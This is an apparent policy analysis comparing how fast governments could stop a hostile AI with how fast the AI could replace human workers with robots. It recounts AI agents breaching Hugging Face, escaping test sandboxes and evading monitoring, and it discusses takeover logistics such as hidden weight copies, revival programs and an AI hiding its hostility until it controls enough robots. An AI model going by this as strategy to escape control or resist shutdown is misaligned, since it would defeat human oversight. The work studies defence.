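OpenAI traced the breach on July 20, blocked the hacking test the same day, and cut most of the research environment's internet connections. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On July 29 it found one more version running with little traffic and shut that down too. OpenAI had needed nine days to find everything it wanted to switch off, even though it was searching its own computers and the agents apparently did not resist.

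OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributes the first long pause in training to the breach and to early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had stopped some of its training for two weeks. By then, smaller training runs and tests were continuing, but the largest planned runs were still on hold. The largest run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

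The September pause was shorter but covered more. After a configuration error let a research model reach the internet on September 20, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and restricted their use inside the company. Training resumed 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some that gave them a route to the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

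OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported other weaknesses they found during a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

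OpenAI could begin each shutdown within a day because it owned the computers and needed nobody's permission. Ben Sliney was in a similar position when he cleared American airspace in 2001. His order stopped a whole industry, though, while OpenAI's pauses affected research and apparently left its released products running. Switching off models that hospitals and power companies rely on would be a harder decision, and OpenAI could not do it alone if copies were running on other companies' machines.

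### Government measures after the breach

Much of the public reaction in Washington came in September. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach early that month, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The signing came 71 days after OpenAI traced the breach, about as long as the aviation security law took in 2001.

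The day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry was already under way when OpenAI admitted in July to its role in the breach, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the breach does not explain why the inquiry began.

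On October 16, three federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which describes ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; NSA, which collects electronic intelligence and protects government networks; and CISA, which helps defend critical infrastructure. They use "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

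Several of the practices address mistakes OpenAI had made. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, rehearse their response and install mechanisms to stop an agent quickly. After an incident, they should pause similar agents and, before restarting, check that the new controls would have caught what happened. OpenAI had restarted its tests on July 7 without understanding how the agents were communicating. Developers should also notify the organizations affected and, after making any legally required reports, share further details with the government. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, courts and insurers will probably treat the practices as a benchmark, even though they are voluntary.

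The security executive writing in TechRadar objects that the guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test agents, and that none of the victims on his list was doing either when an agent reached it. Another gap could matter more against a hostile AI. The guidance counts an agent's action as "instructed" if an attacker planted the instruction, so if a rogue AI planted messages that turned other companies' agents against them, those agents' actions might not count as control incidents.

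The agencies had been working toward such guidance for some time. CISA had already run two exercises with industry to prepare a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, which it describes in *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for officials to add AI incidents to existing emergency procedures (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). The October practices came 15 months after that plan.

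On November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, some participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond. NIST plans to revise its main guide for organizations handling their own computer security incidents. None of these documents is a plan for finding and shutting down a rogue AI across a whole economy.

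### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND had tested how officials would cope without such a plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played the cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the president on national security.

In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks occur abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have since spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

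In every run, participants wanted to shut down the systems most at risk but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which robots and control systems were vulnerable, or how to stop some without stopping all. They would have needed help from the companies that made and operated the equipment, some of them foreign. Some participants thought the machines would need physical off switches built in, since a compromised system might not respond to a remote command. In two runs, participants worried about the security and civil rights problems that built-in switches could create.

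Participants wanted a list of infrastructure to disconnect first. They had none, so they used the same list of critical sectors that officials had used in March 2020. That list was good enough for telling power plant crews to go to work, but it is much less helpful for deciding which machines in a power plant to disconnect.

They also found that the government had no detailed plan for identifying, tracking and switching off compromised systems. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one run, they pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications network they needed to organize a response. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide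 area.

Uncertainty about the attacker delayed the most important decisions, because the government could hardly mobilize against China while asking it for close cooperation. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If the attackers were terrorists, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would have needed China's help immediately to lock down networks.

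Participants suggested some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. A government could authorize these steps before identifying the attacker, much as the FAA grounded every plane on September 11.

### How far the evidence reaches

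RAND scripted the week that passed before participants learned who was responsible, so the exercise does not measure how long attribution takes. The real delay at OpenAI was similar, nine days from the start of the breach, but OpenAI had the agents' files on its own computers. In a larger attack, investigators might have to search the records of thousands of companies while the AI deleted evidence. On the other hand, an attack that killed people would get far more attention than a breach at a company most people had never heard of.

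An exercise can cheaply reveal that officials lack a list, a legal power or a working switch. But it is poor evidence of what they would decide under real pressure, because nobody's career or family is at risk and two hours leave no time for agencies to disagree, find missing information or change their minds. Of the roughly 50 people RAND recruited, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. Only the fourth group was all officials. The scenario assumed that the AI had spread worldwide by the second half, so the participants' pessimism about stopping it does not show how likely such a spread is.

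The finding about shutdowns deserves more weight because OpenAI had trouble locating and containing its models even on computers it controlled. Officials searching for an AI on other people's machines would start with much less information. The incidents are weaker evidence about motivation, since nobody had reason to fear for their life and no worker had to give up wages to stop the agents. They also provide no evidence of how fast factories would replace lost services, because the breaches destroyed nothing that needed replacing.

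### The case on three of the measures

Recognition in this table means recognition by the company, which is a much lower bar than agreement among governments and the public. The authorization lag is short because OpenAI was stopping its own systems.

| Measure | Value for the AI agent incidents |
|---|---|
| Recognition lag | about 8 weeks from the first internal warning to tracing the Hugging Face breach, or 9 days from the start of the breach; about 6 to 11 weeks for the Medicare portal |
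| Authorization lag | less than a day for OpenAI's shutdowns in July and September |
| Stopping time | 3 days from tracing the breach to shutting down the known research models; 9 days including the last version found |

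## How fast an AI could replace lost human workers

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were able to work for days because people kept OpenAI's computers powered and repaired. A hostile AI that lost those workers would have to use robots to do their jobs. How quickly it could replace them would depend on how many workers it needed, how many robots it already controlled, and how fast those robots could build more.

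### How many people an AI needs

Ajeya Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate their own work as soon as machines can do it, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. She also suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because of poor software rather than poor hardware.

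Timothy Lee's median is about 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. In his conversation with Cotra, he recalls visiting the delivery company Starship six years earlier. Its small wheeled robots delivered lunch and seemed to work well, so he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects repairs, reliability and thin profits. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots.

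Lee worries most about repair. A robot is not worth having if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself.

He also doubts that an AI would have the necessary knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers know unwritten details about particular machines. Cotra replies that chipmakers would profit from training AI systems in those skills, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The training would help a hostile AI only if it were finished before the workers were gone, and trial and error would take time, while the AI's existing equipment wore out.

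The two also disagree about how many people the AI would need. Cotra can imagine millions of robots supported by a few thousand people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI told them. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, because jobs such as replacing cable on telephone poles or connecting it in crawl spaces are spread across the world. Even if a robot did 99 percent of each job, somebody would have to be nearby for the rest.

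Lee's argument is strong for an economy that serves everybody. An AI concerned only with its own survival could abandon most of the telephone poles, close some data centers and run fewer copies of itself. Cotra wants researchers to map all the work behind AI and track how many people it requires, which would also help show how small an economy that serves only the AI could be.

### Killing the workers too early

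Heninger's essay for AI Impacts responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that losing to a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. Heninger argues that an AI that killed everyone at once today would probably doom itself too. It might be able to work out how to run the power grid and make chips, but it couldn't be confident without practice, and people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

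A reader objects that Heninger lists the AI's problems without trying to solve them as the AI would, and so misses partial solutions. For example, stockpiling chips and spare parts would give the AI more time before it needed a working chip factory. The reader still agrees that the AI would need people for some time.

Heninger's argument has a larger weakness if Cotra is right about automation. He assumes that an AI practicing these jobs would look suspicious, but companies that want cheaper chips and electricity may ask AI systems to do the work. The AI could then test most of the necessary skills openly, while working for the people who might otherwise have raised the alarm.

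A walkout, unlike a massacre, also leaves the workers alive, so the AI could try to win some of them back. If it kept even a small share of the most skilled people, it would have much less to learn.

### The robots that exist today

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly yearly output was doubling.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
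|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

Most of these machines could not replace a power plant technician. The wheeled robots are mainly vacuum cleaners, and factories usually mount robotic arms in one place. Humanoids are the closest match, but they can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. The six-month doubling time for humanoid output is also hard to extrapolate, because doubling from a few hundred robots is much easier than doubling from a million.

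The number of humanoids in use is equally small. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses an order-of-magnitude estimate of 10,000 for 2025. An AI that controlled every humanoid in the world that year would have had fewer workers than a large car plant.

### What past surges suggest

Denain and Rivière looked at earlier production surges to estimate how fast robot production could grow if demand suddenly jumped. These included American war production in the 1940s and the production of shells and drones for Ukraine. The table gives the annual production multiplier before and after each shock, and the ratio between the two.

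| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.65 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

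The paper concludes that shocks accelerated growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases." Four of the six cases fit that range, while rubber is far above it and drones are below it.

Rubber may be a better guide to humanoid production than tanks are, because humanoid production is starting from almost nothing, as rubber production did. That starting point would otherwise be a reason to set the rubber figure aside. The drone figure could also be set aside because it covers the whole world, not just Ukraine.

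The estimated doubling time depends heavily on which ratios are used. With their narrower range of ratios, Denain and Rivière estimate that a shock could shorten it to 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones. Applying the two outlying ratios to drones gives a range from under 5 months to about 20.

### Factories and gears

The Epoch AI report also examines factories and parts, because growth rates from other industries reveal little about what would limit robot production. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. With unlimited money, a new robot factory in China might take six to nine months, although ten to twelve is more common, and most Western countries need two years or more. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 times as much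 as Tesla has in Texas.

Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears called reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, including six planetary and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply alone would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. But reducers don't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking, and by one estimate, a demand shock could raise output 10- to 30-fold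 by 2030.

They then imagine a shock at the end of 2027 and estimate how many humanoid robots the world could be making three years later. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. An earlier estimate based only on past surges was 10 to 30 million. The lower figures are more reliable because they allow for the year or so in which companies would mostly be building factories.

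### Doubling in about a year

Once robots can do all the work of making robots, their number could grow much faster. In an analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make two rough calculations of the initial doubling time.

One estimate starts from the machines and buildings that factories already use. In American manufacturing, these are worth about twice the value the sector adds each year. If the sector produced only more machines and buildings, it would double its stock of them in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think highly capable AI managers could make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the estimate to a year or less.

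The other calculation estimates how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as the best workers, might be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. But today's robot prices are for robots built in existing factories. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, at great expense. Allowing for this lengthens the estimate to one or two years, but replacing expensive engineers and managers with AI shortens it again to about one.

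Their main text puts the doubling time at around a year, but the appendix containing the calculations ends with an estimate of probably "on the order of a few years." They also call the analysis a rough research note. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar payback calculation and gives months as a possible doubling time.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches about one year by a more detailed route. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. An aluminum smelter, for instance, buys ore, electricity and machining. Other tables show how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, its output would balance when

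output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital

This has to hold for every industry at once. The calculation uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that lets the economy grow fastest. The resulting economy makes mostly machinery, metal, energy and buildings.

The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, covers 398 industries. After allowing for construction delays, poorer ores and the cost of robots and computing, it gives growth rates of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, depending on how many hours the factories run. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, or about 1.2 years at the lower rate and 0.7 years at the higher. If people consume part of the output, these times lengthen to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

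Readers of the technical version disputed whether the economy could make advanced chips fast enough. One thought chips would plausibly become the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is very complex and equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could start expanding chip production earlier to make up for the delays. He admitted he hadn't studied the question in detail. His method is a poor way to settle it, because the tables of what chip factories buy leave out their workers' knowledge.

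Forethought and Binder both arrive at roughly a year, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both rely on the same government statistics about how much capital American industry uses, and both assume that AI can already do every job.

### The slow start

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow at that speed. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the shift from consumer goods to machinery, industry by industry. Output of machinery and metals could double within months because both industries are small compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to expand because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Its output would take about four years to double, but only about two more to double again. The number of robots would rise from almost zero to about 20 million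 around the fourth year.

Electricity output would double in 2.4 years if new plants worked as soon as someone paid for them and every factory ran around the clock. Average construction delays of a few months raise that to about four years.

Binder assumes that people's consumption stays at its present level, which a hostile AI would have no reason to maintain. But the model suggests that even an AI willing to let people starve would not grow faster by saving more than about 70 percent of output, because by then growth is limited by how quickly the makers of machinery can expand. Taking over existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because much of the surplus is housing, shops and hospitals, which are not much use for building factories.

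### The labor these estimates take for granted

All three estimates rely on willing human workers in the years before robots can do everything. Denain and Rivière state that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything in their scenario. The factories for making 10 million humanoid robots a year would need around 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them, not counting the people who make the parts.

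Davidson and Hadshar's payback calculation can leave out human help only because it assumes that capable robots already exist. They expect faster growth in the real world, partly because people will help make the robots. They also expect an even earlier stage in which AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output about tenfold, but a hostile AI could not count on that stage.

Binder's model treats every industry as automated from the first day. But it starts with almost no robots, and existing industries keep up their normal output, so in practice people must still be doing most of the work. He expects that the number of people working in factories might even rise during the boom.

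Once revealed, an AI would have lost many of these people and perhaps the ability to buy things. A robot that earns $240,000 a year can pay for a second robot only if somebody will sell the parts. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, outside investors speed up growth, but they would presumably avoid an AI that governments were trying to destroy.

The doubling times are therefore best read as estimates for an AI that already has a complete, working set of robot-run industries. An AI without one would first have to assemble it from whatever it controlled. If its robots couldn't make an essential part, such as reducers, their number would stop growing when the stock of that part ran out, however fast they could do everything else.

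Cotra's idea of adequacy, the point at which machines can keep some production going on their own, marks the same boundary. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she adds that people could easily miss this point, at least in AI research, because nobody would hand over the work to machines that could barely do it. She also describes a later point, parity, at which removing the AI systems would slow production more than removing the people. An AI that had reached adequacy but not parity could survive a walkout, though with very low output and slow growth.

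### A formula for the wait

A simple formula combines these quantities:

replacement time = start-up delay + doubling time × log₂(workers needed / robots held)

The logarithm is the number of doublings required. An AI with one robot for every eight workers it needs has to double its robots three times, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The start-up delay is the time before robots can make more robots without human help.

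Suppose an AI needs 10 million workers, at the low end of Cotra's guess of tens of millions, and controls 200,000 capable robots. That is about as many humanoids as Denain and Rivière expect the world to be making each year by the end of 2027. The AI needs 50 times as many, or 5.64 doublings, which take about 5.6 years at 12 months each, plus the delay. If it already has 10 million robots, it needs no doublings, and if those robots are also in the right places with the right skills, there is no delay either.

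The table gives the wait in years for an AI that needs 10 million workers, leaving out the start-up delay.

| Robots held | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 17.9 |
| 200,000 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 1 million | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 5 million | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The doubling time matters more than the number of workers. If the AI needed 40 million people instead of 10 million, it would have to double its robots two more times, which would add two years at a 12-month doubling time. If it needed 10 million but each doubling took 24 months, the wait would grow by 5.6 years. Cotra and Lee's disagreement over whether an AI needs thousands of people or millions still matters, because an AI that needed only 100,000 workers would already have enough robots in this example.

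A robot may do more or less work than one person. Binder assumes that a robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time employees. At that rate, the AI would need 2.5 million robots, and the wait would fall to 3.6 years. If each robot did half as much as a person, the wait would be 6.6 years.

The formula also counts every robot as contributing to growth, though the AI would need many of them to keep power plants and data centers running. If this work took up half its robots and growth slowed in proportion, each doubling would take 24 months and the wait would be 11.3 years.

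Existing equipment would have to last until the AI had replaced its human workers. Heninger estimates that AI chips last five to seven years, so an AI that began with 200,000 robots and a 12-month doubling time could start losing chips before then. It could manage with fewer chips for a while. A power failure in the first month would be more dangerous, and the formula doesn't account for that.

An AI that could keep its hostility secret would have a reason to wait until it had more robots. In the table's 12-month column, having 5 million robots instead of 200,000 shortens the time needed to replace lost workers by more than four and a half years. This comparison leaves out how the AI's decision to wait would affect the defenders.

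### Robots that wear out

The table assumes that robots last forever. Zaccone and his coauthors calculate that for a robot population to sustain itself, each robot must help build more than one replacement, on average, before it retires. They divide the number of new robots each existing robot produces per year by the share of robots that retire each year. If the result is above 1, the population grows, and if it is below 1, the population shrinks unless somebody else supplies more robots.

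Suppose a stock of robots would double in 12 months if none wore out. Because new robots start working as soon as they are finished, each robot only has to produce ln 2, or about 0.69, robots a year. If robots last one year on average, each produces about 0.69 successors before it fails, so the stock shrinks by about 26 percent a year. An AI that started with 200,000 robots would have about 147,000 after a year, even though its factories had run the whole time.

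The robots would have to last a little over 17 months to break even. The next table gives results for longer lifetimes, assuming a constant share fails each year.

| Average robot lifetime | Actual doubling time | Time from 200,000 to 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | none; the stock shrinks | never |
| 3 years | 23 months | 10.9 years |
| 5 years | 17 months | 7.9 years |
| 10 years | 14 months | 6.6 years |
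| No wear | 12 months | 5.6 years |

Binder's growth rates already allow for wear, with equipment typically losing 10 to 20 percent of its value each year, so wear shouldn't be subtracted again. His doubling times would lengthen only if robots wore out faster than that. Davidson and Hadshar don't include wear among the corrections to their estimate. If robots failed after a week, as in Lee's example, none of these projections would hold unless repairs were quick and took very little labor.

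Zaccone and colleagues also consider the possibility that robots become more productive as their number grows, for example because larger factories are more efficient. There may then be a critical number of robots below which they wear out faster than they can be replaced, and above which their number grows. The researchers have no data to estimate this threshold, because people organize the factories that make today's robots. Their main projection assumes that robots contribute nothing to making more robots. If the threshold exists, an AI with too few robots might fail completely, whereas the simple formula would predict only a long wait.

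### Faster ways to multiply

Binder thinks existing technology could allow more than one doubling a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates that each doubling would take four to eight months if the economy stopped using production methods designed around people. Mines and factories would no longer need offices, driver's cabs or payroll systems. They could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years ties up resources that a fast-growing economy could use immediately. They could also bring back methods from as early as 1947, which used less machinery and more labor.

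These older methods would shorten the doubling time, but they might not help an AI that was short of robots, because they need more workers. A steel mill that needs fifty workers instead of five may be cheaper to build, but the AI would have to fill the other forty-five jobs with robots.

Much smaller machines might multiply even faster. In *It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman proposes the Autofac, an automated machine shop that would fit into a cubic meter and weigh about 50 kilograms. He starts from an estimate that a machinist would need about a year to build another machine shop. Tools a fifth of the normal size can work about five times as fast, because each part has less distance to move. Working day and night makes the shop another four times as fast, but he doubles the time because robot arms are clumsy. The shop would therefore copy itself in about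 five weeks (1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2).

At that rate, one Autofac could become a thousand in a year and a billion in three years. Growing from 200,000 robots to ten million would take less than seven months. The design uses ordinary metalworking, and machinists have long observed that a machine shop can make nearly all of its own parts.

However, the Autofac can't make its own electronics. Each copy needs about a kilogram of outside parts, including chips, wire and grinding wheels, so a billion copies would need a million tons. Each copy also needs steel and 3 kilowatts of electricity. Feynman suggests the machines could eventually build their own steel mills and windmills, but he hasn't worked out all the details. Without human suppliers, an AI would run out of electronics long before steel.

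Readers with manufacturing experience raised practical problems. One had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its production. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to deal with problems. Others doubted that a machine could make its own precise cutting tools from a few simple alloys. Feynman replied that toolmakers worked out how to make more precise tools from less precise ones between 1750 and 1840, and that he too expects the project to take many years.

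Earlier designs for machines that copy themselves were mostly slower. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey, gives a copying time of one year for a 100-ton lunar factory that NASA proposed in the early 1980s, and about four and a half months for a 20-kilogram machine. It suggests that machines a meter or more across would take months or years to copy themselves unless they could manufacture at the scale of molecules. These figures are what engineers considered plausible, not what anyone has achieved.

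Living things show that much faster copying is physically possible. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days, and one species of bacterium can double in under ten minutes, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Davidson and Hadshar prefer to compare robots with animals that have brains, because a useful machine has to respond to its surroundings. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that, after a long period of technical progress, robots might eventually double in days or weeks at the fastest.

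A reader of Forethought's analysis objects that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make new ones. That limits factories using present-day panels, but duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles faster, so the limit isn't a law of nature. A more basic difficulty is that duckweed only has to copy itself, while a machine that replaced human workers would also have to mine ore, repair transformers and make chips, or grow into something that could.

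Cotra thinks an AI might become self-sufficient through tiny, partly biological machines before it had enough ordinary robots. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but he thinks it might take decades. If it happened quickly, the number of robots in the world would be a poor warning sign. Cotra imagines AI systems directing people and robots in laboratories to make the first of these machines. An AI that had already lost its human workers would have to do that laboratory work with the robots it had left.

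## Comparing the defenders' speed with the AI's

An AI that lost its human workers might need years to replace them with robots, whereas American air traffic controllers cleared the country's airspace in a morning. This comparison overstates the defenders' advantage, because they would also have to replace the services they shut down, and in the historical cases making something new usually took months or years.

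### The cases side by side

| Case | Prior preparation | Recognition lag | Authorization lag | Stopping time | Production time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | 18 months of arms orders and factory building; a working draft | 1 day from the attack; 27 months from the outbreak of war in Europe | none for the declaration of war; 39 days for the War Production Board | up to 25 days for civilian cars | 12 months for 8 million tons of shipping; 22 months to peak war output |
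| September 11 | radar, radios and controllers; a vaccine contract from 2000 | 50 minutes from the first missed reply; 37 months from the embassy bombings | 22 and 39 minutes for the flight orders; 69 days for federal screeners | 2.5 to 4.5 hours | about 12 months for screeners and for smallpox vaccine |
| COVID-19 | home internet; existing mask and ventilator makers; years of mRNA research | 20 to 71 days | 3 days in Wuhan, 8 in California, 12 in Britain | about a month | 37 days for Chinese masks; 5.5 months for GM's ventilators; 14 months for 100 million vaccine doses |
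| Ukraine | old shell plants; a civilian industry making drone parts | none, since officials had warned of the invasion | about 9 months to the Mesquite plant contract; 13 to the EU's promise of shells | nothing stopped | less than 3 years for a million drones in a year; about 4 years for 2 million European shells a year |
| AI agent incidents | OpenAI owned the computers and had responders on call | 9 days from the start of the breach; 8 weeks from the first internal warning | less than a day | 3 to 9 days | nothing to replace |

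The authorization lags for Ukraine are measured from the invasion. The table leaves out RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise because the exercise's designers scripted the week that passed before the players learned who was attacking.

Stopping an activity was faster than producing goods in every case that involved both, but the margin varied. Ending civilian car production took less than a month, while reaching peak war output took almost two years. In 2020, customer visits to American businesses took about a month to reach their low point, and China took a week longer than that to raise its mask production almost sixfold. Stopping is usually faster because fewer things have to go right. A pilot can land without waiting for a supplier, but the Mesquite plant went more than three years without making a usable shell body.

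Some stops were also more complete than others. Every airliner landed and every civilian car line closed, because one authority gave a clear order to people it could reach. In 2020 customers mostly decided for themselves, and visits fell by 60 percent. If power plant crews and technicians behaved like those customers, the AI might keep two-fifths of its workers, which could be enough to keep it running.

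Preparation explains much of the speed, but equipment, contracts and trained people helped more than documents did. About two-fifths of the American buildup came before Pearl Harbor, and Ukraine's drone makers could buy parts that racing hobbyists already used. The officials who cleared American airspace in 2001 probably didn't know a plan for it existed, and preparedness rankings did not predict how well countries handled COVID-19. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of preparation from the effect of how hard each product was to make. Mask production rose quickly partly because China already made 20 million a day and partly because masks are easy to make.

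Authorization lags varied the most, from 22 minutes to 13 months, but much of that variation was foreseeable. People on duty who already had the authority acted within minutes or hours, ministers with existing legal powers acted within days, and legislators who disagreed about the remedy took months. Recognition lags were harder to predict, because a government can find out in advance who has the authority to act but can't know when people will agree that a threat is real. The longest recognition lag in the table is about 2,000 times the shortest, even without counting the earlier signs. The same ratio is about 300 for stopping times and about 40 for production times.

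The sample is also biased in the defenders' favor, because every threat in it became obvious and got a response. A threat that nobody recognized in time would have no recognition lag to report, so it could not be in the table.

### Three scenarios

In each scenario below, time is measured from when governments and the public accept that the AI is hostile, which excludes the recognition lag. The AI needs 10 million workers and can double its number of robots every 12 months, so its replacement time is one year per doubling, plus any start-up delay.

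| What the AI holds | AI's replacement time | Defenders' stopping time | Defenders' production time | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 robots | about 9 years | days to about 3 months, including authorization | months to years for lost services | whether people stop working for the AI and keep it shut down |
| 5 to 10 million robots | 1 year or less | unknown, since robots don't walk out | 1 to 4 years for weapons and substitutes | whether the defenders can disable most of the robots at once |
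| A territory or a loyal workforce | none for a small enough economy | months for an embargo, longer for a war | 1 to 4 years | whether outsiders trade with the AI and how long its stocks last |

An AI with 20,000 robots would be in a weak position. If the defenders took 69 days to agree on a law, as Congress did over airport screening, and another month to carry it out, they would finish in about 100 days, before the AI was a third of the way through its first doubling. Even with Feynman's Autofac, which nobody has built, the AI would need about ten months.

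The defenders could still lose by restarting services too soon. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could hide copies of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, on many home devices. It could also leave behind a program that follows the news and revives the AI once governments relax their measures. He therefore wants each measure to stay in force until investigators verify that the threat is gone. OpenAI needed nine days to find every version of one model on its own computers, and searching everyone else's could take years. The defenders would lack many services during the search, so their production time would matter even though they had won the first race. They would depend on stocks, as the United States did with rubber in 1942.

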